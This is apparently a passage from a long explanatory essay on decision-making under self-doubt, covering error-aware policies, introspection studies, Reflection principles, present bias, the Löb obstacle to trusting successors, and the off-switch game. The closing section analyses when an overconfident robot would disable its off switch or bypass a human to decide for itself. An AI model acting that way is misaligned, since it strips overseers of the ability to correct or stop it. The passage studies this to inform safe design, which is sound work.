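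The agent doesn't need to know exactly why a policy works. It might learn from experience that refusing to reveal secrets tends to lead to better outcomes, without working out which predictors respond to this policy or how. This makes the approach promising for an agent that can't read its code, but Appel didn't manage to make it work with a logical inductor.

### Policies for an agent that makes mistakes

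So far, each agent has carried out the policy it chose. A real agent may forget a step, misread an observation or suffer a hardware fault, so what it does may differ from what it chose to do. It can allow for this by averaging a policy's value over the possible errors, like the comparison of attempts in the cosmic-ray problem:

V(π) = Σₑ P(e) × U(π carried out with error e)

The sum includes the case of no error. The idea resembles the "trembling hand" that the economist Reinhard Selten introduced into game theory in 1975. Selten imagined players who occasionally choose a strategy by mistake, and used this to rule out equilibria that make sense only if nobody ever makes one. He let the probability of a mistake approach zero, whereas an agent choosing a policy should use its actual error rate.

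Suppose a policy has n steps and pays 10 if the agent carries out every step correctly, but costs 100 if it makes any mistake. A simpler policy always pays 5. If the agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, independently of the others, the first policy is worth

10 × 0.99ⁿ − 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) = 110 × 0.99ⁿ − 100

| Steps | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 5.7 |
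| 5 | 4.6 |
| 10 | −0.5 |

The agent should choose the complicated policy if that policy has four steps or fewer, and the simple policy otherwise. An agent that ignored its mistakes would always choose the complicated policy, because it would expect to get 10.

A small difference in an agent's estimate of its own error rate can change which policy it chooses. At five steps, the complicated policy is better if the error rate is below about 0.93%, so an agent that believes its rate is 0.9% chooses that policy, while one that believes its rate is 1% chooses the simple one. Few agents know their error rates that precisely. An agent may gain more from checking its work than from refining its estimate. If checks catch and correct nine errors in ten, the five-step policy is worth about 9.5, so it remains better than the simple policy even if checking reduces that value by 4.

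The complicated policy's value also depends on whether errors occur together. Suppose that 1% of the time a fault spoils every step, and otherwise the agent makes no mistakes. The error rate per step is still 1%, but the complicated policy is now worth 8.9 however many steps it has. An agent that knew only its average error rate could not tell these cases apart.

Errors matter in a different way when others respond to the agent's policy. In a variant of the twins' game, Cooper and colleagues give Dorothea a drug that makes her choose at random 20% of the time. She then cooperates with probability 0.9 if she decides to cooperate and 0.1 if she decides to defect. In either case, she expects Theodora to cooperate with the same probability as she does. Deciding to cooperate is therefore worth 2.9 to her and deciding to defect 2.1, compared with 3 and 2 if neither twin made mistakes. The drug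 reduces the advantage of deciding to cooperate from 1 to 0.8, but cooperating is still the better decision.

Averaging covers only errors the agent has thought of, and it depends on the agent calculating the average correctly. A fault that made the agent underestimate its error rate would also make complicated policies look better than they are.

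## How far an agent should trust its own judgement

An agent estimates its error rate with the same mind that makes the errors. People can't read their own program, so they usually rely on introspection to find out what they feel or want, and why. Psychologists have found that introspection often gives wrong answers.

### Reasons that didn't move anyone

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment disguised as a consumer survey. They showed 52 passers-by four pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

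In another of their experiments, students read a scene from a novel, which in some versions included a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene, but 86% of those who read it said it had made the scene more moving. Students whose version left it out saw it afterwards and predicted much the same effect. The readers' reports about their own minds were therefore no better than other people's guesses, which suggests that the readers were guessing too.

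Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they accepted that people might do better under other conditions. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have drawn the wrong conclusion from the stocking experiment. It holds that introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, not the causes of the decision, and that people who explain a choice afterwards are using memory and reasoning instead of introspection. This may be a sound defence of introspection, but it doesn't help an agent predict its own behaviour. To know what it would choose if someone rearranged the stockings, the agent needs to know what causes its choices.

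The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people make mistakes even about their current experience. For example, many people believe they see most of a room in sharp detail, when they see only a small area that way at any moment.

### Williamson's cold morning

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that even careful introspection has limits. A mental state is "luminous" if anyone who is in it is able to know that they are. Feeling cold seems to be a clear example. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out Williamson's case against it. A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, and feels hot by noon. She warms up so slowly that she notices no change from one millisecond to the next, although she pays close attention to whether she feels cold. These four claims can't all be true:

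1. At dawn she feels cold.
2. Whenever she feels cold, she knows it.
3. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
4. At noon she doesn't feel cold.

The first two claims imply that she knows at dawn that she feels cold. The third implies that she still feels cold a millisecond later, and the second implies that she knows that too. Millions of such steps lead to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon. Williamson rejects the second claim, so at some point in the morning she feels cold but can't know it.

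Most critics reject the third claim instead. Williamson bases it on the idea that a belief isn't knowledge if it could easily have been wrong. If the woman is about to stop feeling cold, she could easily go on believing that she feels cold for a moment too long. Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, replies that this assumes that feelings and beliefs about them can be completely independent, even after ideal reflection. No defender of luminosity would accept that. If the two are connected closely enough, the belief might end at the same moment as the feeling.

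Srinivasan answers that such perfect timing could still be luck. Human beliefs tend to persist, so on an almost identical morning the belief would have outlasted the feeling. Srinivasan also gives a version of the argument based on degrees of confidence, which is meant to work even if feelings and beliefs are connected. Both versions depend on facts about how human beliefs work, so they might not apply to an agent built differently.

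The argument concerns borderline states, and it doesn't show that a freezing person might fail to notice the cold. It therefore only partly weakens the tickle defence, which relies on agents noticing their own desires. A smoke-lover with a strong craving can know about it, but one with a very faint craving may not be able to.

### Van Fraassen's reflection principle

An agent that can't observe itself perfectly might still trust the beliefs it will have after more thought or evidence. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle, called Reflection, that requires this. Write P₀(A) for the agent's present credence in A, meaning the probability it assigns to A, and P₁(A) for its credence at some later time. The principle is

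P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

If the agent supposes that it will later be 80% confident of rain, then on that supposition it should be 80% confident now. Its present credence should therefore equal the credence it expects to have later, on average. Logical inductors approximately follow a similar rule.

An agent that expects something to damage its judgement should not follow the Reflection principle. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) discusses the philosopher David Christensen's example of a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take LSQ knows that they will soon have this belief, so under Reflection they should already be 99% confident that they can fly.

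Forgetting causes the same trouble. A person eating spaghetti may know that they will later forget this meal and remember only that they have spaghetti on 10% of evenings. Under Reflection, they should be 10% confident that they are eating spaghetti now.

Van Fraassen defended the principle by showing that anyone who violates it can be led into a certain loss. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of taking LSQ and thinks it has a 1% chance of being able to fly, whether or not it takes the drug. A bookmaker offers it three deals, each of which seems fair to the agent at the time:

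1. Today the agent sells the bookmaker a ticket for 1 cent. The ticket pays $1 if the agent can fly. They cancel the sale if the agent doesn't take the drug.
2. The agent bets 49 cents at even odds that it will take the drug.
3. If it takes the drug, the agent buys the ticket back for 99 cents.

If the agent takes the drug, it loses 98 cents on the ticket and wins 49 cents on the bet. If it doesn't, it loses the bet. Either way, it is 49 cents worse off.

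Briggs argues that this loss reveals self-doubt rather than incoherence. An incoherent agent has beliefs that conflict with one another, while a self-doubting agent only suspects, perhaps correctly, that its beliefs are or will be faulty. Here the agent loses money because of the price it will pay while drugged. It could prevent the loss by believing today that the drug will enable it to fly, but it would then be adopting the delusion early.

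Green and Hitchcock (1994) say in *Reflections on Reflection* that van Fraassen treats a statement of one's own probability as a commitment instead of a description of oneself. On that view, it is odd to announce a future belief while disowning it, much as it is odd to make a promise one expects to break. But a person who takes the drug LSQ can't keep a clear head just by committing to it, so they still need to allow for the drug's effects.

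### Briggs's correction

Briggs keeps Reflection for agents that are certain of two things: that they will respond correctly to their evidence, and that this evidence will be true. Few agents can be certain of either, so Briggs adds a correction for everyone else:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is the average amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the credence its evidence will support. D is positive if the agent expects to be overconfident and negative if it expects to be underconfident.

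Suppose an agent is 90% sure that its friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. If Persi doesn't know, he will guess. He is so persuasive that the agent will be certain of whatever he says. If he says heads, the probability of heads is really

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

The agent's later credence in heads will be 1, so D is 0.05. Its credence in heads today, given that it will become certain of heads, should be 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

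D is again 0.05 if Persi talks faster when he is guessing but the agent believes him anyway, because the agent then has a 90% chance of being right to be certain and a 10% chance of being overconfident by 0.5.

In the LSQ case, the drug-induced belief provides no information about flying. The correction therefore cancels it completely, and the agent's credence stays where it was. In another case Briggs discusses, a scientist expects to find good evidence against a hypothesis. The correction there is zero, and the scientist should become less confident now because the expected change of mind would be justified.

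Briggs's formula follows from the rules of probability, so an agent can't use it to learn how biased its judgement is. An agent that underestimates its bias will make too small a correction. D can also be zero for an agent that makes large errors, if it thinks it is equally likely to err in either direction. The agent then has no reason to adjust its credence up or down, but it shouldn't conclude that it is reliable.

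### The unmarked clock

Even an agent that responds perfectly to its evidence may be unsure that it has done so. Christensen and Adam Elga each adapted a puzzle of Williamson's to show what follows from this. Christensen (2010), in *Rational Reflection*, imagines Chloe looking at a clock with a minute hand but no markings. The hand is at 21 minutes past, but Chloe can't quite distinguish this from nearby positions. For each position, the table shows how confident she should be that the hand is there, and how confident she should have been that it was at 21 if it had been there instead.

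| Position of the hand | Chloe's credence in this position | Rational credence in 21 if the hand is here |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 21 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 22 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 23 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Elsewhere | 0.1 | Below 0.1 |

Suppose Chloe sees this table and knows that it is correct. She is 0.3 confident that the hand is at 21. But 0.3 is the rational credence only if the hand is at 21, and it is lower everywhere else. Multiplying the two columns and adding the results shows that she should expect the rational credence to be between 0.19 and 0.20. So although her credence is exactly right, she thinks that it is probably too high and certainly not too low.

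One might expect a rational agent to treat the rational credence as an expert opinion. This is Reflection again, with "the rational credence" in place of "my later credence":

P(A | the rational credence in A is r) = r

Chloe can't obey this rule. If she supposes that the rational credence in 21 is 0.3, she can infer from the table that the hand is at 21. On that supposition she should be certain of 21, not 0.3 confident of it.

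Elga's solution is a rule called New Reflection. Let Q be a complete set of credences that might be the rational ones. Then

P(A | Q is rational) = Q(A | Q is rational)

Someone with credences Q may not know that Q is rational. New Reflection therefore requires an agent who supposes that Q is rational to adopt Q updated on that information. In Chloe's case, both sides of the equation are 1 if the hand is at 21 and 0 if it is anywhere else. Her overall credence in 21 is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so she can keep it.

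A credence can be rational even if it is at the very edge of the range that the agent thinks might be rational, as Chloe's is. *Be modest* (Dorst 2021) shows that a ban on such credences would make it irrational ever to be uncertain about what is rational. An agent with imperfect eyesight can't reasonably be expected always to be certain which credence is rational.

In *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, McCutcheon (2018) objects that ideal agents make only random errors, never systematic ones, and that both versions of the puzzle ignore this. Even if this objection saves the original rule for ideal agents, other agents still need a rule that allows for systematic errors.

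### When to let an expert decide

New Reflection is easy to satisfy, perhaps too easy. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two possibilities, a and b, and a supposed expert who always gives a probability of 0.8 to the false one. An agent that considers a and b equally likely can still obey New Reflection, because anyone who learns the expert's credences can work out which possibility is true. But the agent would be foolish to bet as the expert does, since every such bet loses.

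Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to let the expert make one's decisions. They show that this is equivalent to a rule they call Total Trust. For any quantity X and any number t,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

For a single statement, the rule requires the agent's credence to be at least 80% on the supposition that the expert's credence is at least 80%. The agent needn't match the expert's credence exactly, which Reflection would require. Chloe's credence in 21 passes this test. If she supposes that the rational credence in 21 is at least 0.2, the hand must be at 20, 21 or 22, and her credence in 21 becomes 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The false expert fails, because when its credence in *a* is at least 0.8, the probability of *a* is 0.

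The expert can also be the agent's own later self. An agent that obeys Total Trust towards its later self should be happy to let that self make its decisions. If it expects to take LSQ, a hypothetical drug that makes people believe they can fly, it shouldn't leave decisions about flying to its later self, though it might still leave it a decision about lunch. Dorst and colleagues allow for trust limited to particular questions, as when someone trusts a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas.

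### When correct reasoning comes under suspicion

An agent sometimes gets evidence about its own reliability after it has finished reasoning. Christensen describes a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach an airstrip 50 miles beyond the planned one. The pilot then notices that the altimeter reads 10,825 feet. At that height, lack of oxygen can impair judgement without the pilot feeling any different. Christensen holds that the pilot should become less confident about the fuel, even if the altimeter is faulty and the calculation was perfect.

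The altitude is no evidence about how much fuel is in the tank. It matters only because it casts doubt on the pilot's reasoning. Suppose the pilot was 99% confident, now sees a 20% chance of being impaired, and thinks that an impaired pilot's calculation would be right only 60% of the time. The new credence is

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.912

Let landing at the planned airstrip be worth 0, reaching the distant one 1, and running out of fuel −50. At the original credence, flying on had an expected value of 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49. At the new credence, its expected value is about −3.5, so the pilot should go to the planned airstrip.

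Self-doubt doesn't always require an agent to change its credence. In another of Christensen's examples, Ava is 70% confident that a Democrat will be the next US president. She doubts that exactly 70% is right, but her error could be in either direction, so she stays at 70%. Brayden, a Republican, is also 70% confident but learns that he consistently overestimates how likely unpleasant possibilities are, so he should lower his credence.

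Learning something true about what is rational can require an agent to change a credence that was correct. Suppose a bettor studies a horse's record and rightly concludes that it has a 40% chance of finishing in the money. A perfectly reliable oracle then says that the record supports a credence of at least 40%. The bettor now knows that 40% might be too low but can't be too high, so they should raise their credence.

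In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum limits this kind of self-doubt with his Fixed Point Thesis: "Mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." The thesis covers only requirements that can be worked out by reasoning alone. For example, someone who misreads a rule a friend wrote on a napkin may have a false belief about it without being irrational.

Titelbaum argues that a mistaken view about what rationality requires can't be rational. The argument starts from the premise that akrasia, or going against one's own view of what is rational, is irrational. Suppose rationality requires a certain belief, given someone's evidence, but the person thinks rationality forbids it. They are akratic if they hold the belief and break the requirement if they give it up, so they can't avoid irrationality while they keep the mistaken view.

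Titelbaum concludes from the thesis that when two equally rational people with the same evidence disagree, whoever originally judged the evidence correctly should stand firm. Many philosophers think instead that both should move towards each other's opinions. For the pilot, Titelbaum's view suggests that if the fuel figures support flying on, it would be a mistake of rationality to conclude that they don't. On this reading, the pilot who calculated correctly may fly to the distant airstrip.

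But a pilot who calculated badly would feel just as confident. Both pilots see the same altimeter reading, and neither can follow the instruction "stand firm if you were right" without knowing whether their own calculation was right. Averaged over all the pilots who might be in this position, flying on is worth about −3.5, so an agent choosing a policy beforehand would pick going to the planned airstrip. Titelbaum says he is evaluating people's states of mind, not telling them what to do. His thesis might therefore be right about which pilot reasoned flawlessly, while Christensen gives the better advice for making the decision.

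Titelbaum is more convincing when he says that some rules have to be beyond doubt. He notes that an agent that isn't certain of basic logic may violate basic rules of consistency. For instance, it might be more confident that all humans are mortal than that one particular human is. The pilot's revised figure of 0.912 depends on arithmetic, which impairment could also affect. An agent that doubted every step of its reasoning couldn't calculate how much doubt was appropriate.

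### Approving an equally strong successor

An agent may also have to decide whether to trust a newer version of itself. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only on what they can prove, and found that Löb's theorem is an obstacle to such trust.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if its formal system, T, proves that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. It can't predict which actions the successor will consider, so it needs a general guarantee. For every action a, it must prove

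□safe(a) → safe(a)

Suppose an agent takes an action only if a theory T proves that the action is safe. To approve a successor that follows the same rule, the agent must prove in T that if T proves an action safe, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. T would therefore have to prove that every action is safe, including unsafe ones such as drinking acid, so the agent can't approve the successor.

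The agent could get around this by checking each of its successor's proofs, but then it would gain little from having a faster successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed that a theory of trust should work even when the agent can't predict what its successor will do, which they called the Vingean principle.

Another way is for the successor to use a weaker system. The designer starts with a basic system and adds the assumption that it is reliable, then adds the assumption that the resulting system is reliable, and so on. An agent whose system has ten such layers can approve a successor with nine, which can approve one with eight. The tenth successor has none of these assumptions left and can't approve a replacement as strong as itself.

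The third possibility is to use probabilities instead of proofs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that an agent reasoning this way would approve its successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) tries to show this.

### When an agent would leave itself unchanged

Demski and colleagues define trust this way: one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times, or a person and an AI system. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them, so that they repeat over time like tiles on a floor. Causal decision theory doesn't tile, because an agent that follows it and expects to face Newcomb's problem would rather turn itself into an agent that takes only one box.

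Demski and colleagues' first theorem concerns the version of updateless decision theory in which an agent chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that the agent's payoff depends only on how it behaves, not on how it came to behave that way. For any policy that involves rewriting itself, another policy then produces the same behaviour and payoff without any rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles every response in advance and never has to trust a later decision.

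An agent that chooses each response separately, as in Dai's first version of the theory, can have a reason to modify itself. In the coin example, it may settle for $10 on each side of the coin, and would then gain by rewriting itself to take $20 on both.

Demski and colleagues rule out coordination problems like this one and assume that each modification fixes only one response. They prove that the agent then has no reason to modify itself, by an argument that runs roughly as follows:

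1. Forcing a later response is worth the same as pretending to force it and then giving that response anyway.
2. No forced response is worth more than the best available response.
3. The agent expects the response that its decision procedure picks later to be worth at least as much as the best one.
4. It is certain that it will use that procedure later, so it gains nothing by forcing a response now.

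This satisfies the Vingean principle, because the agent doesn't need to know which response it will give. But Demski and colleagues admit that step 3 is a strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They haven't yet proved a similar result for agents with limited computing time.

Step 4 is the harder assumption to meet for an agent unsure of its own program. The theorem requires the agent to be certain that it will follow the same decision procedure later, and it does not account for faulty hardware. Suppose a healthy later self would make a choice worth 10, but there is a 5% chance that a fault will lead it to make one worth −50. Waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7. If the agent can commit now to a response worth 8, it should, even though a healthy later self would have chosen better.

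## Committing oneself or deferring to others when one's judgement may fail

An agent that doubts its later judgement can commit itself in two ways. It can bind itself by removing options, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. Or it can resolve to follow a plan, like someone who decides to stop at two drinks. Unlike binding, a resolution works only if the agent doesn't later abandon it.

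The value of both depends on how well the agent predicts itself. Suppose again that a later self would make a choice worth 10 if healthy and −50 if faulty, and that the agent can bind itself now to a response worth 8. If q is the probability that the later self will be healthy, waiting is worth

10q − 50(1 − q) = 60q − 50

Binding is better when q is below about 96.7%. An agent that puts q at 95% should bind itself, while one that puts it at 98% should wait. Resolving to choose well would not help here, because the failure comes from a faulty chip and resolutions help only with failures that intentions can influence, such as giving in to temptation. Even with those failures, an agent that overrates its willpower may skip the binding it needs.

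### Underestimating one's own impatience

The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, give an everyday example of a plan that fails. In February, almost everyone would choose seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 over eight hours on April 15, but when April 1 comes, most people put the work off.

Economists call this present bias. In the standard model, a person values a series of payoffs u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, starting today, at

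u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

The factor δ represents ordinary impatience, which is the same between any two neighbouring days. The factor β, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight given to everything that isn't happening now. In the examples below, δ is close enough to 1 to ignore.

Suppose a task gives an agent a utility of −10 on the day it does the task and 15 the day after. The agent can do the task today or tomorrow, and its β is 0.5. Today, the agent values doing the task immediately at −10 + 0.5 × 15 = −2.5, so it declines. It values doing the task tomorrow at 0.5 × (−10 + 15) = 2.5, so it wants its later self to do it. But tomorrow, the later self will value doing the task immediately at −2.5 and will also decline.

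Whether the agent foresees this depends on the β it expects to have tomorrow. If it expects a β of at least 2/3, then −10 + 15β is at least 0, so it expects to do the task. It therefore sees no need to bind itself, and never does the task. An agent that knows its β will be 0.5 would give up as much as 2.5 in present value for a way to bind itself. An agent that expects a β of 0.6 is also wrong about itself, but it predicts that it won't do the task, so it has a reason to bind itself.

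In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) call people partially naive if they know they will have self-control problems but underestimate them. In their model, a person can do a task on any day and benefits from it every day afterwards. Someone who underestimates their self-control problems even slightly can then put off the task forever.

For example, suppose that moving her savings to a better account would cost a woman 10 in effort and then bring her 3 a day. With a β of 0.5, she prefers a delay of d days to acting now if

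10 × (1 − 0.5) > 0.5 × 3 × d

This holds for up to three days. If she knows this about herself, she realises she can't rely on her later selves to act sooner than she would. Within four days she reaches a day when waiting would mean a delay of four more days, so she acts.

Now suppose she believes that her β will be 0.53 from tomorrow on. At that value she would tolerate a delay of only two days, so she expects that if she waits today, she will move the money within three days. She finds that delay acceptable, so she waits. She reasons the same way every day and never moves the money.

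O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any error of this kind, however small, there is some choice of tasks that would make the person delay forever. In any particular situation, though, a small enough error usually does no harm.

Extra options can also cause delay. Suppose that someone with a β of 0.5 believes she will have no present bias from tomorrow on. She can do a small task that takes 4 units of effort and brings 5 units of benefit a day. Waiting a day would save her 4 × 0.5 = 2 and lose her 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so she does it at once. If she could instead do a large task that takes 20 units of effort and brings 10 units of benefit a day, she would plan to do that one, because it is worth more in the long run. But putting off the large task for a day would save her 10 and lose her only 5, so each day she plans to do it tomorrow, and she does neither task. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that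 an employee might similarly join a retirement plan immediately if it had one investment option, but delay if she had to choose among many.

In their model, the person also has "complete naivete about her naivete", because she expects her later selves to share her present, mistaken belief about her self-control. The model assumes that she never learns from her broken plans. O'Donoghue and Rabin think people do learn in practice, but slowly and without applying the lesson to other tasks.

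Knowing about one's present bias can also be harmful if one has no way to bind oneself. Suppose that a bottle of wine would give its owner 4 units of pleasure this week, 7 next week, 12 in the third week and 20 in the fourth, and that her β is again 0.5. If she is naive, she plans to wait for the 20 but drinks the wine in the third week, because 12 now is better than 0.5 × 20 = 10. If she knows about her bias, she foresees this. Waiting in the second week would then be worth only 0.5 × 12 = 6 to her, so she would drink the wine for 7. She foresees that too, so waiting in the first week is worth only 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, and she drinks it immediately for 4. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that self-knowledge makes people less likely to put off unpleasant tasks but more likely to take rewards too soon.

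### The gym study

The best-known evidence that people mispredict their self-control comes from *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006), which analysed three years of contract and attendance records for 7,752 members of three US health clubs. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of over $70 went an average of 4.3 times a month. They paid more than $17 per expected visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. On average, they could have saved $600 over their membership.

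According to Hear This Idea's *Tads Ciecierski-Holmes on Gym Membership and Behavioural Economics*, a podcast episode about the study, people expected to go to the gym about twice as often as they did. This counts against the explanation that these members foresaw their laziness and chose a flat fee, which makes each extra visit free, as a mild way of binding themselves. People who were deliberately paying to overcome their laziness should have made better forecasts.

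Members also seem to have overestimated how quickly they would cancel. Those on monthly contracts paid extra to be able to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had committed to a year. On average, 2.31 months passed between a member's last visit and cancellation. Wanting to exercise more can't explain why members paid for months without going. We can't tell from the records what each member believed, however, and some may have misjudged how busy they would be rather than how lazy.

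### Professor Procrastinate

People also have to decide whether to accept tasks that they could do but might not. In a standard example from ethics, a student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper that the student will present at job interviews. The professor is perfectly able to do it, but if she agrees, she will keep putting it off until it is too late. The philosopher Holly Smith devised this version in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made the example famous in 1986. With illustrative values, the outcomes are:

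| Professor's choice | Result for the student | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees and comments | A first-rate job | 10 |
| Declines | Mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job | 6 |
| Agrees but doesn't comment | No job | 0 |

Actualists think she should decline, because agreeing would be worse given what she would actually do afterwards. Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her.

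The main objection to possibilism is that following its advice can lead to the worst outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), possibilists reply that the professor has two kinds of obligation. In their view, she ought to agree and write the comments, but given that she won't write them, she ought to decline.

Critics add that any sensible friend would advise her to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman answers that the best advice is sometimes false. He imagines a child who always does the opposite of what people tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right, even though he ought to.

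The main objection to actualism is that it lets people off too easily, since the professor escapes a duty only because she is unreliable. Simple versions of actualism also give her obligations she can't jointly meet. She ought to agree and then comment, because that would be better than declining, but she also ought to decline.

Actualists seem to have the better answer for someone deciding what to do. The student needs comments, and the professor's ability to write them doesn't help if she won't use it. Other people can still blame her for her laziness. But the actualist answer requires her to predict whether she would write the comments. If the probability that she would is q, agreeing is worth 10q, so she should agree only if q is above 60%. If she overestimates q, the student may miss out on a job, and if she underestimates it, the professor may turn down work she would have finished.

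A third view, securitism, considers only what the professor can ensure through her present intentions. She should agree if resolving today to write the comments would make her write them, and decline if she would put them off anyway. She might also bind herself, perhaps by giving a colleague $500 to keep if she misses the deadline.

### Rules for a corrupted reasoner

The professor at least knows how she tends to fail. An agent is in a worse position if a bias affects the reasoning it would use to detect the bias. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, calls this running on "corrupted hardware". He suggests that people may have evolved to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for everyone's good, while acting in ways that benefit themselves. If so, a person's belief that they should take power is weak evidence that they should.

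His remedy is to identify the behaviour that the bias produces and adopt a rule against it, such as never cheating to gain power, even for the good of the group. He notes that the wording matters, because if the rule forbids cheating "even when it seems beneficial", people will answer that in their case it really is beneficial.

Such a rule can be worth having even if breaking it would sometimes be right. Suppose that breaking the rule would gain 100 in one situation out of 1,000 and lose 10 in each of the others. The agent always recognises a real exception, but its bias makes 5% of the other situations look like exceptions too. It therefore sees about 50 false exceptions for every real one, so a convincing argument for breaking the rule has only about a 2% chance of being right. If the agent trusts its judgement, it gains 100 and loses about 500 over the 1,000 situations. It would do better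 to follow the rule every time and miss the real exception.

If an agent could reliably estimate its chance of error, it would do better to include that chance in each calculation than to follow a rule. But the bias may affect this estimate too, especially when the agent is tempted. A rule lets the agent rely on an estimate it made earlier, or on what happened when other people reasoned the same way. In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky applies the same idea to a rule against deceiving oneself. Someone who thinks of a clever reason to break that rule is more likely to be mistaken than to have found a real exception.

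The rule can be too strict. In the example above, if only 0.5% of ordinary situations looked like exceptions, the agent would gain 100 and lose about 50 by trusting its judgement, so the rule would do more harm than good. The gain and loss are equal at about 1%.

Real exceptions can also be serious. Yudkowsky discusses the thought experiment in which the only way to save five people from a train is to push someone in front of it. He thinks it is a dodge to reply that no human can be certain enough of those facts to act on them, because the world can force such choices on people. In *Ethical Injunctions*, he describes how Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying material for the Nazi atomic programme, killing 18 people. He doesn't condemn them, although he thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built the bomb anyway.

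A rule can also target the wrong bias. Yudkowsky imagines minds that overestimate how much their self-interested actions harm others. They would need a rule to do what benefits themselves even when it seems harmful. Without it, they might refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. To choose a good rule, an agent therefore has to know which way its judgement errs.

Some rules are useful even to people whose judgement is sound. *What Deontological Bars?* discusses the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Any leader will seem disastrous to someone with a gun, so without the rule every leader would face constant assassination attempts. A LessWrong entry titled *ethical injunction* gives the example of a priest who hears a confession from someone planning a murder. Breaking his silence might save a life, but people planning murders would not confess to priests who made exceptions.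 As in updateless decision theory, the priest should judge the whole policy rather than the single case.

### The off-switch game

Instead of relying on a rule, an agent can let someone else decide. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examine when it would want to. A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a human. It wants what is best for her but doesn't know U. It can do one of three things:

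- Act immediately, bypassing the human, which is worth U.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose that the human knows U and always chooses well. She then allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if it is negative, so waiting is worth the larger of U and 0. The robot's expected gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

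E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

For example, suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2, so without the human it would switch itself off and get 0. If it waits, it gets 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, for an expected value of 6. The gain from deferring is therefore 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain is never negative with such an overseer, and is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

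A robot that is wrongly certain that U is +10 expects 10 whether it acts or waits, so it sees no gain in deferring. If it also thinks that the human makes the wrong choice 1% of the time, waiting is worth only 9.9 to it, and it prefers to disable the switch. The uncertain robot is much more tolerant. If the human is wrong with probability e whatever U is, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

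This is better than switching off as long as the human is wrong less than about 43% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from deferring = σ² × R − |μ| × C

Here R measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as U rises, and C is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. Deferring is therefore most valuable when the robot is very unsure about U and the human's decision depends on U. By contrast, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows that it should drive safely and the toddler's decisions give it almost no information about whether it is doing so.

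Making a robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies will make worse choices and be less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that in their model the robot can learn about U only from the human's response. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

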